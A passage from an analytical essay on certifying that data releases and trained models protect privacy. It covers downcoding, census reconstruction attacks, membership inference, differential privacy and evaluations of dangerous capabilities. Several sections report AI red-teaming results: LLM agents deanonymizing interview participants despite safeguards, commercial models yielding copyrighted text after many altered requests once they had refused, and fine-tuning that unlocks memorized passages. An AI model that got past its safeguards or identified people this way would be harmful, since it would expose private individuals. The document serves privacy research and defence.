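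Any competent expert could catch this by counting again at the end. The last step in HHS's workflow is to evaluate the changed data, which would have exposed the error. But the same thing could happen after an expert has signed. A hospital might delete some records from a certified file, perhaps because those patients objected, and wrongly assume that under k-anonymity a smaller file must be safer. Differential privacy does not have this weakness, because its guarantee holds whatever people do to the output, as long as they don't go back to the original data.

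### Downcoding

An expert who worries about overlooking a quasi-identifier could treat every column as one, so that all the records in a group match completely. Cohen proved that even this sometimes fails to provide meaningful protection, contrary to what defenders of k-anonymity had assumed. Cohen's attack, called downcoding, recovers hidden values from the released file alone.

Cohen illustrates the idea with four people and two yes-or-no details. The released version is 2-anonymous:

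| Original record | Released record |
|---|---|
| Old, rich | Old, (deleted) |
| Not old, not rich | Not old, not rich |
| Old, not rich | Old, (deleted) |
| Not old, not rich | Not old, not rich |

The two old people's records match because the software has deleted whether they are rich. If both or neither had been rich, the records would have matched without the deletion. The deletion was necessary only if the two people differed, so a reader can tell that the original data contained one old, rich person and one old person who was not rich, and that neither matched anyone else in it.

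This reasoning works only if the software never hides more than it has to. Cohen calls such software minimal. Minimality appeals to researchers because it preserves as much detail as possible, but it also means that every deletion reveals something about the data.

With larger files, the attack can recover much more. Cohen describes data that fall into clusters of, for example, ten records when k is 10. Nine records in each cluster lie close to its center in every column, while the tenth is far from the center in many columns. To make all ten match, the software has to give a wide range in those columns. It gives narrow ranges in the others because it removes no more detail than it must. The wide ranges therefore show where the tenth record is unusual. Cohen proves that for suitable data of this kind, an attacker can almost always recover hidden detail in a fixed share of the records, and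 in at least three-eighths of the columns of each of those records.

Cohen chose the data, and the scheme for making values less exact, so that the attack would work, and a hospital's records may look nothing like that data. Cohen replies that even a contrived example proves that the protection depends on an unstated assumption about the data. Cohen adds that such clusters could arise in practice if an analyst simplified a complicated data set by sorting it into groups of about k similar records.

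The reply is right about the theory, but there is little evidence that downcoding threatens actual releases. Cohen did not test the attack on any de-identification software and knew of no package that guarantees minimal output. It is unclear whether anyone can test a particular file for the weakness, so even an excellent expert may be unable to rule it out. The expert could make the attack harder by sometimes hiding values unnecessarily, since a hidden value would then no longer prove that the records differed. Researchers would lose some detail as a result.

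### How totals can reveal records

Enough published totals can determine the individual records behind them, although many organizations publish totals because they seem safer than records. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), a post that other privacy researchers co-signed, gives the example of a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend. Each town has one brewery and one bottling company, and the government publishes only totals that combine at least two businesses.

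Suppose that the beer businesses employ 14 people in North Bend and 12 in South Bend, and that across the county 17 people work in brewing and 9 in bottling. Several combinations of staff numbers fit these four totals. Now suppose that a fifth total shows that the county's two publicly owned businesses, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler, employ 15 people. Adding 14, 17 and 15 gives 46. That sum counts the North Bend brewery's staff three times and every other business's staff once. Subtracting the county's 26 beer employees leaves 20, which is twice the brewery's staff. The brewery therefore employs 10 people, and anyone can then work out the staff numbers of the other three businesses.

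The 2010 census produced more than 150 billion totals. Many of them described single census blocks, which can have just one resident. The Census Bureau protected the data by swapping some households between locations before it calculated the totals. Under its rules, the swapped records were still too risky to publish in full, so it released only a 10% sample of them and named no area with fewer than 100,000 people. But it allowed block-level tables based on the same records without further protection. Statistical agencies had worked this way for half a century because they assumed that totals reveal less than records.

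Abowd, Adams and colleagues tested that assumption while working for the Bureau, in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023). They tried to recover each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity from 34 of the published tables. They wrote every total as an equation, as in the brewery example, and used software to find a set of people that satisfied all the equations.

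In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fitted the published totals when ages were grouped into bands. The software could prove this from the public tables, so an attacker would know that these records exactly matched the swapped ones. Swapping had changed little, since 96.4% of the swapped records still agreed with people's real answers. *Anonymization*, a review of the field, calls the Bureau's work the only documented success of this type of attack on real published statistics.

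### The dispute over chance

The reconstructed records did not include names, so an attacker would need a list of names, addresses, sexes and ages to identify people. The attacker could then learn each person's race and ethnicity from the matching record. The Bureau tested this attack and published early results during a lawsuit over its plans for the 2020 census.

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had not compared its results with guessing. The Bureau had reported that 46.48% of the reconstructed people matched someone on the same block in exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated 10,000 blocks and found that a random combination of age and sex matched someone on the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would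 be right 77.8% of the time. Together, these guesses would produce a match in 40.9% of cases, not far below the Bureau's figure.

*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023), a reply from the Bureau's side, objects that the simulation measures only the chance of finding some person of a given age and sex on a random block. Several random guesses could match the same resident, whereas Abowd and colleagues allowed each resident to be matched only once. The 46.48% figure also requires an exact age match, and the block tables often do not give exact ages. In the later paper, 91.9% of the reconstructed records matched people's real answers when ages were grouped into bands.

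Abowd and colleagues also added the comparison with guessing. They tested two attackers, one with commercial data from about 2010 and one with perfect knowledge of everyone's block, sex and age. They also tested two ways of guessing. One always chose the most common race and ethnicity on the block, and the other chose at random in proportion to how common each answer was there. The table shows how often each method gave the right race and ethnicity when it found a match.

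| People | Attacker's list | Reconstruction | Most common answer | Random in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Commercial | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone | Perfect | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Most vulnerable | Commercial | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Most vulnerable | Perfect | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

For the population as a whole, reconstruction was about as good as guessing, as Ruggles and Van Riper had argued. It was much more accurate for the 3.36 million people who were the only ones of their sex and age band on their block, differed from most of their neighbors in race or ethnicity, and lived where only one reconstruction was possible. The attacker with perfect knowledge found a match for 2.42 million of them and was right about 2.30 million.

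Suppose a block has nine White residents and one Asian resident. Someone who guesses that everyone is White will be right about nine of the ten without learning anything from anyone's census form. That guess is always wrong about the Asian resident, but reconstruction is usually right. If that resident had not answered the census, the tables would not have included their answer, so the attacker's success comes from the resident's own form, which the Bureau had promised to keep confidential.

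The comparison supports Ruggles and Van Riper's criticism of the early national figures, but not their conclusion that reconstruction performs little better than random guessing. An early hint of this came from their own simulation, in which random guesses of age and sex were right only 2.6% of the time on blocks with fewer than ten people. The Bureau matched all four characteristics on blocks of that size just over 20% of the time.

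Muralidhar (2022) raised a separate objection in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and each gives people different identities, so the Bureau had no reason to trust the one it found. This would be a serious problem if the reconstructions differed much, but Abowd and colleagues calculated that they could differ in at most 20.1% of records nationwide when ages are grouped into bands, and could not differ at all for the 97 million people.

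The practical harm is less certain. Ruggles and Van Riper point out that race, age and sex are not very sensitive and that attackers can often find them in public records. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, reports that there is no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal an identified person's answers. Abowd and colleagues respond that a larger attack, which they did not carry out, could show whether a couple is in a same-sex marriage, whether a child is adopted or whether a household has more people than its lease allows.

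### When the whole profession is wrong

A better expert probably would not have stopped publication of the 2010 tables. The computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim had predicted attacks of this kind in 2003, but major textbooks recommended separate rules for tables and records, and the Bureau's staff followed the normal practice of their profession. HIPAA's requirement of "generally accepted" methods offers no protection when the accepted method has a flaw that few people have noticed.

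The Bureau found the problem by attacking its own release during a periodic review. For the 2020 census, it switched to a system based on differential privacy. When Abowd and colleagues applied that system to the 2010 data, the reconstruction attack was right about the most vulnerable group only about 22% of the time, about as often as random guessing in proportion would be. When half of all households were swapped instead, the attack was still right more than three-quarters of the time.

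Experts may not always be free to use the best remedy. Ruggles and Van Riper opposed the new system because its random errors make statistics on small areas less useful for research. On June 4, 2026, the Secretary of Commerce banned the addition of noise to the Bureau's statistics. According to Dwork, the order rules out both differential privacy and swapping. The order requires the Bureau to publish coarser figures and allows it to withhold figures only as a last resort. Dwork uses the brewery example to argue that coarser figures can still expose people when someone combines the figures.

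Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that the order may reduce the new public data available for redistricting and other uses. According to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, Bureau officials have since conceded that they will not be able to publish some data. An expert in their position who finds a risk may have to choose between releasing less data and approving a method known to be weak.

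### Language models as attackers

An expert's analysis can also become outdated because attackers improve. Until recently, identifying the speaker in a long interview took hours of searching and some knowledge of the subject. Language models that can search the web now do much of that work.

On December 4, 2025, the AI company Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work. An AI interviewer had spoken with 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Anthropic had redacted some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tested whether widely available AI tools could identify the scientists.

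Twenty-four of the 125 scientists had discussed work that seemed to be published. An AI agent looked for the publications and rated its confidence in each match. It gave its highest rating in seven cases, and Li accepted six of them after comparing the transcripts with the publications. Those six are 25% of the interviews Li tried and about 5% of all the scientists' interviews. Some of the publications were dissertations, which identify the speaker because they have only one author, while a paper with several authors narrows the search to a small group.

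Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents, so an attacker could try all 1,250 transcripts for less than $625. The models' built-in safeguards did not reliably prevent the attack. The scientists could face unpleasant consequences, because some had criticized colleagues, admitted to weak technical skills or described uses of AI that might break a journal's rules.

Two later studies suggest that the problem is wider. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) report that their agent identified both interview participants and users of Hacker News, an online forum, "at high precision". Most of the names it proposed were therefore right, but this does not show what share of people it could identify. They conclude that people who write under pseudonyms can no longer assume that identifying them would take too much effort.

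*AgentDoxx* (2026) covers all 1,250 transcripts. A first pass produced a candidate with high or very high confidence for 124 of them (9.9%). These candidates are unconfirmed. The model can name different people when it searches again from the same transcript, particularly if the speaker has a common type of job, so the study checks candidates over several rounds.

The transcripts are not an example of a failed certificate. Anthropic told Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li counters that participants may not have understood the risk. The interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that their comments would not be attributed to them personally.

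If Anthropic had asked an expert to certify the transcripts, a good one should have found the problem. The necessary tools were already on the market, and Li reported the first results to the company one day after the release. But the expert would have had to look beyond the usual quasi-identifiers, such as birth date and ZIP code. A description of an unusual research project can single someone out more effectively than those two together, even though a transcript doesn't record the project in a separate field.

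The 25% figure may not apply to medical text. Scientists publish detailed accounts of their projects under their own names, and a search engine can find these, but few patients publish their laboratory results. The risk is probably greatest for patients who write about their illness online or whose accident was in the news, as in Sweeney's study of Washington hospital records.

Easier searching also changes the risk calculation for ordinary tables. Records in groups of three meet the 0.09 limit if the chance of a re-identification attempt is 0.2, Ontario's 2016 value for a recipient with medium security and low motive and capacity. If an AI tool raises the recipient's motive and capacity to medium, the chance of an attempt rises to 0.3 and the overall risk to 0.10, which is above the limit.

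Experts who approved data ten years ago could not have tested it against these tools. Even a test with today's best model would not cover information that appears later. In Li's seventh case, the agent found earlier papers by what seemed to be the same team, but the paper the scientist had described was probably still under review. Li did not count the case as a success and warned that identification would become more likely once the paper came out. An expert who checked that transcript in December 2025 could have missed the match even after a thorough search of published work.

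## Certifying that a trained model will not leak its data

A hospital can train a language model on its clinic notes and release the model without releasing the notes themselves. An expert certifying that release would have no columns to inspect and no matching records to count. The expert could attack the model to see whether it reveals training data, or rely on a mathematical proof about how the developer trained it. A successful attack shows that the model leaks, but a failed one is only weak evidence that it does not. A proof is much stronger evidence, but only for the data it covers.

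### How a model can reveal training data

In extraction, someone gets a model to output text that it memorized during training. For example, a user might type the opening of a discharge letter and receive the rest of the real letter. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes earlier research that found models memorize more if they are larger, if a passage appears repeatedly in the training data, or if the user supplies more of the original text.

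Membership inference is an attempt to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. An attacker who already has the record can measure how well the model predicts it. This works because a model usually predicts text it was trained on better than similar text it was not trained on.

In attribute inference, an attacker who knows some facts about a patient uses the model to infer another, such as a psychiatric diagnosis. The model's output may reveal that fact in words that appear nowhere in the training data. Such leaks are hard to recognize because a good medical model also predicts correctly for patients who were not in its training data.

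Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, had trouble telling memorization from medical knowledge in a model trained on coded hospital records. For a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell, the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. For a 48-year-old with a history of falls and a short emergency visit, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the futures it generated. The researchers suggest changing a detail such as the patient's age and running the model again. If the diagnosis disappears, the model may have memorized that patient. But drinking problems are more common at some ages, so the diagnosis could also disappear because the model has learned that pattern, and the test cannot always tell the difference.

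### What takes the place of a row

A trained model has no rows to match to patients, so the expert has to measure each patient's influence on the model, meaning how differently it would behave if the developer had left that patient out. Retraining a large model without each patient in turn would cost far too much, so researchers usually compare the model's behavior on patients who were in the training data with its behavior on similar patients who were not.

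The expert has to consider everything the data contain about a patient. Doctors often copy text from one note into the next, which gives the model several chances to memorize it. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that a near-copy can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, and that the usual methods of removing duplicates leave near-copies in place. A note that would be safe alone may therefore be unsafe alongside the patient's other notes, or a relative's notes about the same family history.

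### Why the false-positive rate matters

Suppose a clinic trained a model on the records of 1,000 patients. An attacker has records of those patients and of 10,000 other people, and wants to know which of them attended the clinic. The table compares two possible attacks.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (share of the patients it flags) | 50% | 5% |
| False-positive rate (share of the others it flags) | 10% | 0.1% |
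| Patients correctly flagged | 500 | 50 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance that a flagged person was a patient | 33% | 83% |
| Average accuracy across the two groups | 70% | 52% |

Attack B's average accuracy is barely better than random guessing. But the attack is worse for the 50 patients it finds, because the attacker can be fairly sure about each of them. Privacy researchers therefore measure the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

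Many studies instead report the AUROC, which is the chance that an attack gives a higher score to a random person from the training data than to a random outsider. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Like average accuracy, the AUROC can be close to 0.5 even when the model exposes a few patients badly.

Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many outsiders. With only 100, a single mistake already makes the rate 1%.

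### What differential privacy can prove

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability that training produces any particular model, which also limits membership inference. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping how much each example can change the parameters at each training step and adding random noise.

Consider all the possible models that would lead a certain attacker to conclude that a patient was in the data. If the patient was in the data, the probability that training produces one of these models is the attack's true-positive rate. If the patient was not, it is the false-positive rate. The definition says that one probability can be at most e^ε times the other, so

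true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Here δ (delta) is a tiny extra allowance in the relaxed version of the definition that developers generally use for models. Ignoring δ, a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives these limits:

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 8 | No useful limit |

When ε is 8, the formula gives 298%. Applying the same definition to people the attack does not flag gives a limit of 99.97%, which is hardly more useful. A model trained with an ε of 8 may still resist every known attack, but the proof does not show that it will.

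Auditors can also use the formula in reverse, to find a minimum value for ε. Attack B's measured true-positive rate is 50 times its false-positive rate, which implies that ε is at least the natural logarithm of 50, or about 3.9. The auditor should allow for sampling error, though, because Attack B flagged only 10 of the 10,000 outsiders. Its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 0.18%, and its true-positive rate could be as low as 3.7%, so the auditor could say only that ε is at least about 3.0. If the developer had claimed an ε of 1, there would still have to be a mistake in the proof or the software.

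An attack cannot put an upper limit on ε. If it does no better than guessing, the two rates are equal and the formula shows only that ε is at least zero, which is true by definition. A better attack may later show that ε is higher.

A differential privacy proof covers future attacks too, but the strength of its guarantee depends on the unit of data it protects. Suppose the developer proves an ε of 1 for each clinic note. For a patient with 14 notes, the guarantee weakens to an ε of 14, because the e^ε factors for the notes multiply, and this puts almost no limit on membership inference. An expert should therefore ask for a proof whose unit is the patient.

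The proof may also cover only part of the training. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The more common shortcut is to apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. The paper warns that calling the result "private" can create a false sense of security, because the original model may already have memorized personal information, which private fine-tuning does not erase.

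### Extraction from language models

A model can output a sentence from its training data without having memorized it, because some sentences are easy to predict. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, a language model whose training data are public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after training ended. They gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each passage and checked whether its continuation matched the original exactly.

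| Length the model had to reproduce | Passages in the training data | Passages from after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For the short continuations, the model succeeded about a quarter as often on passages it could not have memorized as on training passages. A tester who looked only at the training passages would have counted all 7.54% as leaks. Long matches are stronger evidence of memorization, but a test that accepts only those would miss a patient's name followed by "HIV positive".

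Cooper and colleagues propose a way to set the threshold for claiming that a model has memorized a passage. The tester chooses a false-positive rate in advance, then calculates how likely the model is to generate each suspect passage and each of a set of similar passages from outside the training data. The tester claims memorization only when a suspect passage is more likely than nearly all of the outside passages. Conformal privacy auditing uses the same reasoning. The tester makes no claim about a passage that falls below the threshold, since a different prompt might still extract it.

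They also distinguish what a model has memorized from what a user could realistically extract. By their test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but a user who made 100,000 attempts at each passage would probably extract only 12.3% of the book word for word. Extracting some of the remaining passages would take longer than the age of the universe.

Safeguards in commercial products make extraction harder but do not rule it out. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, obtained long passages of copyrighted books from four commercial models in 2025, although most of their attempts yielded far less. Two of the models complied when asked to continue a book's opening. The other two refused at first, until the researchers sent many altered versions of the request.

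Fine-tuning can also make a model output memorized text that it normally would not. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models to expand plot summaries into full prose. The models then reproduced passages from books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

How much they reproduced is in dispute. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the study's main measure counts matches as short as five words, when researchers normally require about 37, and that the summaries in the prompts may have given away some of the wording. But Cooper accepts that the longest passages are genuine and that fine-tuning can reveal earlier training data. This matters for a certificate because an expert who tested only the original model could have missed the leak.

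The results on books show what kinds of failure are possible, but an expert cannot use them to estimate how often a medical model would leak, because a famous book may appear in the training data many times and a clinic note might appear once.

### Models trained on health records

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System to suggest diagnoses. Its first suggestion was right 54.8% of the time, up from 48.6% before fine-tuning. But when the researchers gave it the beginnings of the training records, it reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names.

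The researchers had left the identifiers in the records to see how much the model would memorize. Removing them first would have prevented many of these leaks, but probably not all. The team read 200 of the outputs that overlapped most with the records and found 30 identifiers that its detection software had missed. It also found 98 other sensitive details, such as substance use and family deaths, that the usual definitions of protected information don't cover.

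Fine-tuning can affect the risk of leakage differently for different kinds of identifier. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), which includes tests on records from a Munich hospital, reports that fine-tuning on real data sometimes made dates and postcodes harder to extract, while names remained at risk. An expert who combined all identifiers into one score could overlook the risk to names.

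Few outsiders have the beginning of a patient's record. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested what people could learn with more ordinary information. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small family practices, and left the identifiers in. They then prompted it to write notes about particular patients and used another AI model to check whether these notes revealed any of six sensitive conditions, such as HIV, abortion or depression.

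To separate leaks from good guesses, they repeated the test on patients whose notes were not in the training data but who had a similar age, sex and number of notes. The last column of the table shows how much better the model did on the patients it had trained on than on these similar patients.

| What the attacker knows | Average AUROC for training patients | Advantage over other patients |
|---|---|---|
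| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus some medications | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, birth date, last visit date, doctor, clinic | 0.74 | 0.22 |

Someone who knew only public facts could learn almost nothing. The details in the last row would appear in an appointment reminder, so a spouse or a billing clerk could have them. With those details, the AUROC reached 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. Almost 96% of the notes the model wrote contained text copied from the patient's real notes, on average from nearly three visits.

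Some of these figures need careful interpretation. The AUROC for each condition counts only the outputs that mentioned it, so the HIV figure leaves out cases in which the model did not mention HIV. About half of the patients in each test had the condition being tested, whereas only 0.9% of the training patients had HIV, so a positive answer would be less reliable in an ordinary clinic. The team had also selected only training patients with at least one of the six conditions. Standard phrases such as "negative for chest pain", which reveal little about anyone, made up 36% of the copied words, but they cannot explain why the model did so much better on the patients it had trained on.

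The most reassuring results come from a much smaller model that predicts coded events, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, rather than writing text. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues trained it on the records of 228,508 hospital patients for *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026). They gave the model just enough of a patient's history to single that patient out and let it generate the rest. At its most accurate stage, the model produced a depression diagnosis in 16.4% of attempts for training patients who had one and in 16.8% for similar patients outside the training data. The attack therefore revealed nothing about depression that the model had learned from those particular patients.

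They also ran a test that medical knowledge could not affect. They gave every patient a random label, A or B, and trained a second model on the labeled records. Nothing in a person's health predicts the label, so a model can do better than chance only by memorizing it. The AUROC was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for others, so the model had memorized a little. They then deliberately overtrained a third model on just 1,000 patients, and the same test recovered the labels almost perfectly.

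The third model makes the weak result more convincing because it shows that the test would have detected severe memorization. An expert could require such a check before accepting any failed attack as evidence. But the model with random labels was not the one a hospital would use, and it does not show whether diagnoses leak as easily as labels.

The two studies may have reached such different results because Ronaghi and colleagues used a model almost 200 times as large, trained it on free text with names, and selected patients with sensitive conditions. An expert could infer little about a third model from either result.

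### Checking models in British research environments

Britain's trusted research environments have the existing practice closest to expert determination for models. In these secure computing systems, approved researchers analyze confidential data without taking a copy away. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) explains that before any result leaves, the environment's staff must independently check what it could reveal about individuals.

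Staff know what to look for in a table, such as a count of two patients, but a trained model is much harder to check by eye. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that trusted research environments had no mature process for checking models and relied partly on manual checks that were probably inadequate. It warns that a model may still leak data even if a checker sees nothing revealing in it. However, if the environments refuse to release models, other scientists cannot reproduce the research.

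Jefferson and colleagues responded with guidelines for releasing models, from a British project called GRAIMATTER. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes another response, SACRO-ML, a software package that attacks a model before it leaves the environment. In one of these attacks, called a likelihood-ratio attack, the checker trains several models on similar data, some with a certain patient's record and some without, and notes how confident each model is about that record. The checker then sees which group the real model's confidence resembles more. The package can also assess some risks before training, which saves the work of building a model that staff would later refuse to release.

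As in an expert determination, a person with relevant skills judges a particular release before it happens. Unlike most attackers, the staff can see the training data and know which answers are right, so they can find leaks that an outsider would struggle to confirm. Passing the attacks in the package does not show that a model would resist others.

### When the law treats a model as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data, so developers have a strong interest in whether a model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed this question in Opinion 28/2024.

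Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) explain in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* that, under the GDPR, information is personal if someone could reasonably link it to a specific person, given the means available to the relevant recipient. A model's output can therefore be personal data even if it contains no name. The EU's AI Act adds duties to manage risk but sets no limit for memorization or membership inference.

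If the GDPR still applies to a model, the resulting duties can be hard to carry out. In one hypothetical case, patients withdraw their consent after a hospital has contributed their records to a model. The hospital can delete the records, but they have already influenced the model's parameters.

How HIPAA treats leaks from models is also unsettled. Safe Harbor requires that a hospital have no actual knowledge that the data could identify someone, and evidence that a model reproduces patient information could mean that the hospital no longer meets this condition. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues consider it uncertain how the condition applies to such leaks.

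Companies nevertheless offer expert determinations that involve models. Datavant's *Where AI Meets Health Data Privacy*, an undated article by a company that sells such services, recommends a test for overfitting, in which a model learns individual patients rather than general patterns. The developer holds back about 20% of the data, trains on the rest and compares the model's accuracy on the two parts. Much better accuracy on the training data suggests overfitting. According to Datavant, similar accuracy can indicate that the model has not overfitted.

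The test can catch a badly overfitted model, but it is too weak to support a certificate by itself. Li and colleagues found that memorization rose sharply by the third or fourth pass through the training data, while performance on held-back patients kept improving until the seventh. A developer who stopped at the most accurate version would have kept a model that had memorized a good deal. A few exposed patients may also barely change an average. If a model memorized 50 patients out of 100,000, its accuracy on the training data would rise by at most 0.05 percentage points.

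Datavant also suggests training only on data de-identified so thoroughly that they would remain safe if the model revealed them. This is a better basis for a certificate, as long as the original determination covers everyone who will use the model. Suppose an expert approves a file for one university team because the risk is 0.07, given that the file's records match in groups of three and the chance of an attack is 0.2. If the team trains a model that can reproduce the records and puts the model online, the chance of an attack should rise to 1, as for any public release, and the risk to 0.33, far above the 0.09 limit.

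### Which parts of the HIPAA procedure carry over

The anticipated recipient is the part of HIPAA's standard that applies best to trained models. Ronaghi and colleagues' results show that a model that is nearly harmless when used by a stranger can be dangerous when used by a patient's spouse. An expert could list who will have access, decide what each group is likely to know about patients, and test the model with that information.

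The requirement for a qualified person also applies to trained models, although the skills are different. Someone who has spent years grouping ages and ZIP codes may never have run a membership inference attack. "Generally accepted" methods are harder to find. Differential privacy has a settled definition, but specialists still disagree even about how many matching words show memorization.

There is no accepted threshold, and neither an AUROC nor ε can be compared with the 0.09 limit. An expert could certify that no tested attack found more than 0.3% of the patients at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That claim would be clear and checkable, but unlike the minimum counts in published tables, it has no body of precedent to show whether people would accept it.

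An expert can examine everything that the recipient of a patient file will see, but a model gives different answers each time it is queried. If one answer in 10,000 reveals a patient's diagnosis, a user who asks 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it, and one who asks 30,000 times has a 95% chance. A certificate that relies on attacks therefore has to state how many queries the expert assumed, and the hospital has to enforce that limit, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the parameters. A differential privacy guarantee holds for any number of queries, because the output it covers is the whole model.

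Most attack results are no longer useful after a model is fine-tuned, so the expert would have to repeat the tests, as with a conformal audit. A differential privacy guarantee still protects the original patients after fine-tuning on other data, but it does not protect the patients in the new data. If a hospital fine-tunes a certified model on its own discharge letters, those letters need a separate analysis.

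Many hospital systems also connect a model to a store of current records, which it searches when a doctor asks a question. Such a system could show one patient's results to the wrong person even if the model's parameters contained no patient data, so testing the parameters would not find this fault. The expert would have to check which records each user can retrieve through the model, and check again whenever the hospital connects a new source.

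The legal effect of HIPAA certification is the hardest part to apply to models. HIPAA exempts de-identified data from the Privacy Rule with no expiry date, which makes some sense for a file that stays the same. A model certificate would need to cover one version, with stated users, connections and query limits, and lapse when any of these changed. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could withdraw the model if someone found a better attack, but a developer that publishes the parameters could not, just as a hospital cannot withdraw files it has already sent out.

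## Certifying that a model's dangerous capabilities pose little risk

An expert certifying that a model will not leak its training data can list the patients a leak would harm, but nobody can list the people who might be harmed by a model that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. An expert assessing such a model has to judge what people could do with it, and much of the reassuring evidence comes from tests in which the model failed to do something dangerous. Those failures can support a narrow claim about what the model is unable to do, but they rarely show that serious harm is very unlikely, because that usually takes far more tests than anyone can run.

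### Translating the HIPAA rule

Each term in HIPAA's rule has a rough counterpart for dangerous capabilities:

| Term in the HIPAA rule | Counterpart for a capability | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated recipient | Everyone who will have access to the model | Good for a model with known users |
| Reasonably available information | Tools, other models, textbooks and further training | Partial |
| "Could be used" | What the model makes possible, whatever its users intend | Good |
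| To identify | To cause serious harm | Poor |
| A subject of the information | Anyone a user might harm | Poor |
| Very small risk | A limit on the probability of harm that depends on its severity | Poor, because developers mostly set limits on capability |
| Generally accepted methods | Capability evaluations | Partial |
| Documented methods and results | A written account of the tests | Good |

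The idea of a recipient works best when a developer runs the model on its own servers, where it can check who the users are and limit what they do. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its recipients include the most capable attackers, just as they would for a patient file posted on a website.

For an AI model, the equivalent of HIPAA's "reasonably available information" is whatever a user could add to the model, such as web search, software that helps it carry out long tasks, or further training. A HIPAA expert considers what the recipient of the data could look up, but an expert assessing a model also has to consider what the recipient could build. Cost matters in both cases. For example, a million-dollar training run would deter a lone amateur but not a government.

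Identification is much harder to translate to AI. Someone who holds the patients' names can check whether a record has been matched to the right person. It would be unethical to test whether a model would help people start an epidemic by letting them try, so testers use harmless substitutes, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. They then have to argue that the same skill would matter to an attacker.

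A "very small" risk also needs a unit. HIPAA experts usually state the risk per record. The review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives examples of units from other industries. US aviation rules set a limit of one per billion flight-hours for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

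For an AI model, the unit could be a query, a user or a year of use. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), widely used models answer billions of queries a day. If every query carried a one-in-a-million risk of a dangerous answer, that would mean at least a thousand dangerous answers a day.

### From a test result to a claim about risk

A capability evaluation can support a claim of low risk through an argument like this:

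1. The expert describes how someone could cause the harm with the model's help.
2. The expert identifies a step that this person could not complete alone.
3. Testers give the model tasks that are no harder than that step.
4. The model fails, even though the testers have tried to bring out its full ability.
5. The expert concludes that the model would not supply the missing help.

In tests for dangerous capabilities, a model's failure is more informative than its success. A model that cannot do an easy version of a step needed for an attack probably cannot do the real step, but a model that can answer questions about laboratory work may still be useless to an attacker who lacks equipment or practical skill.

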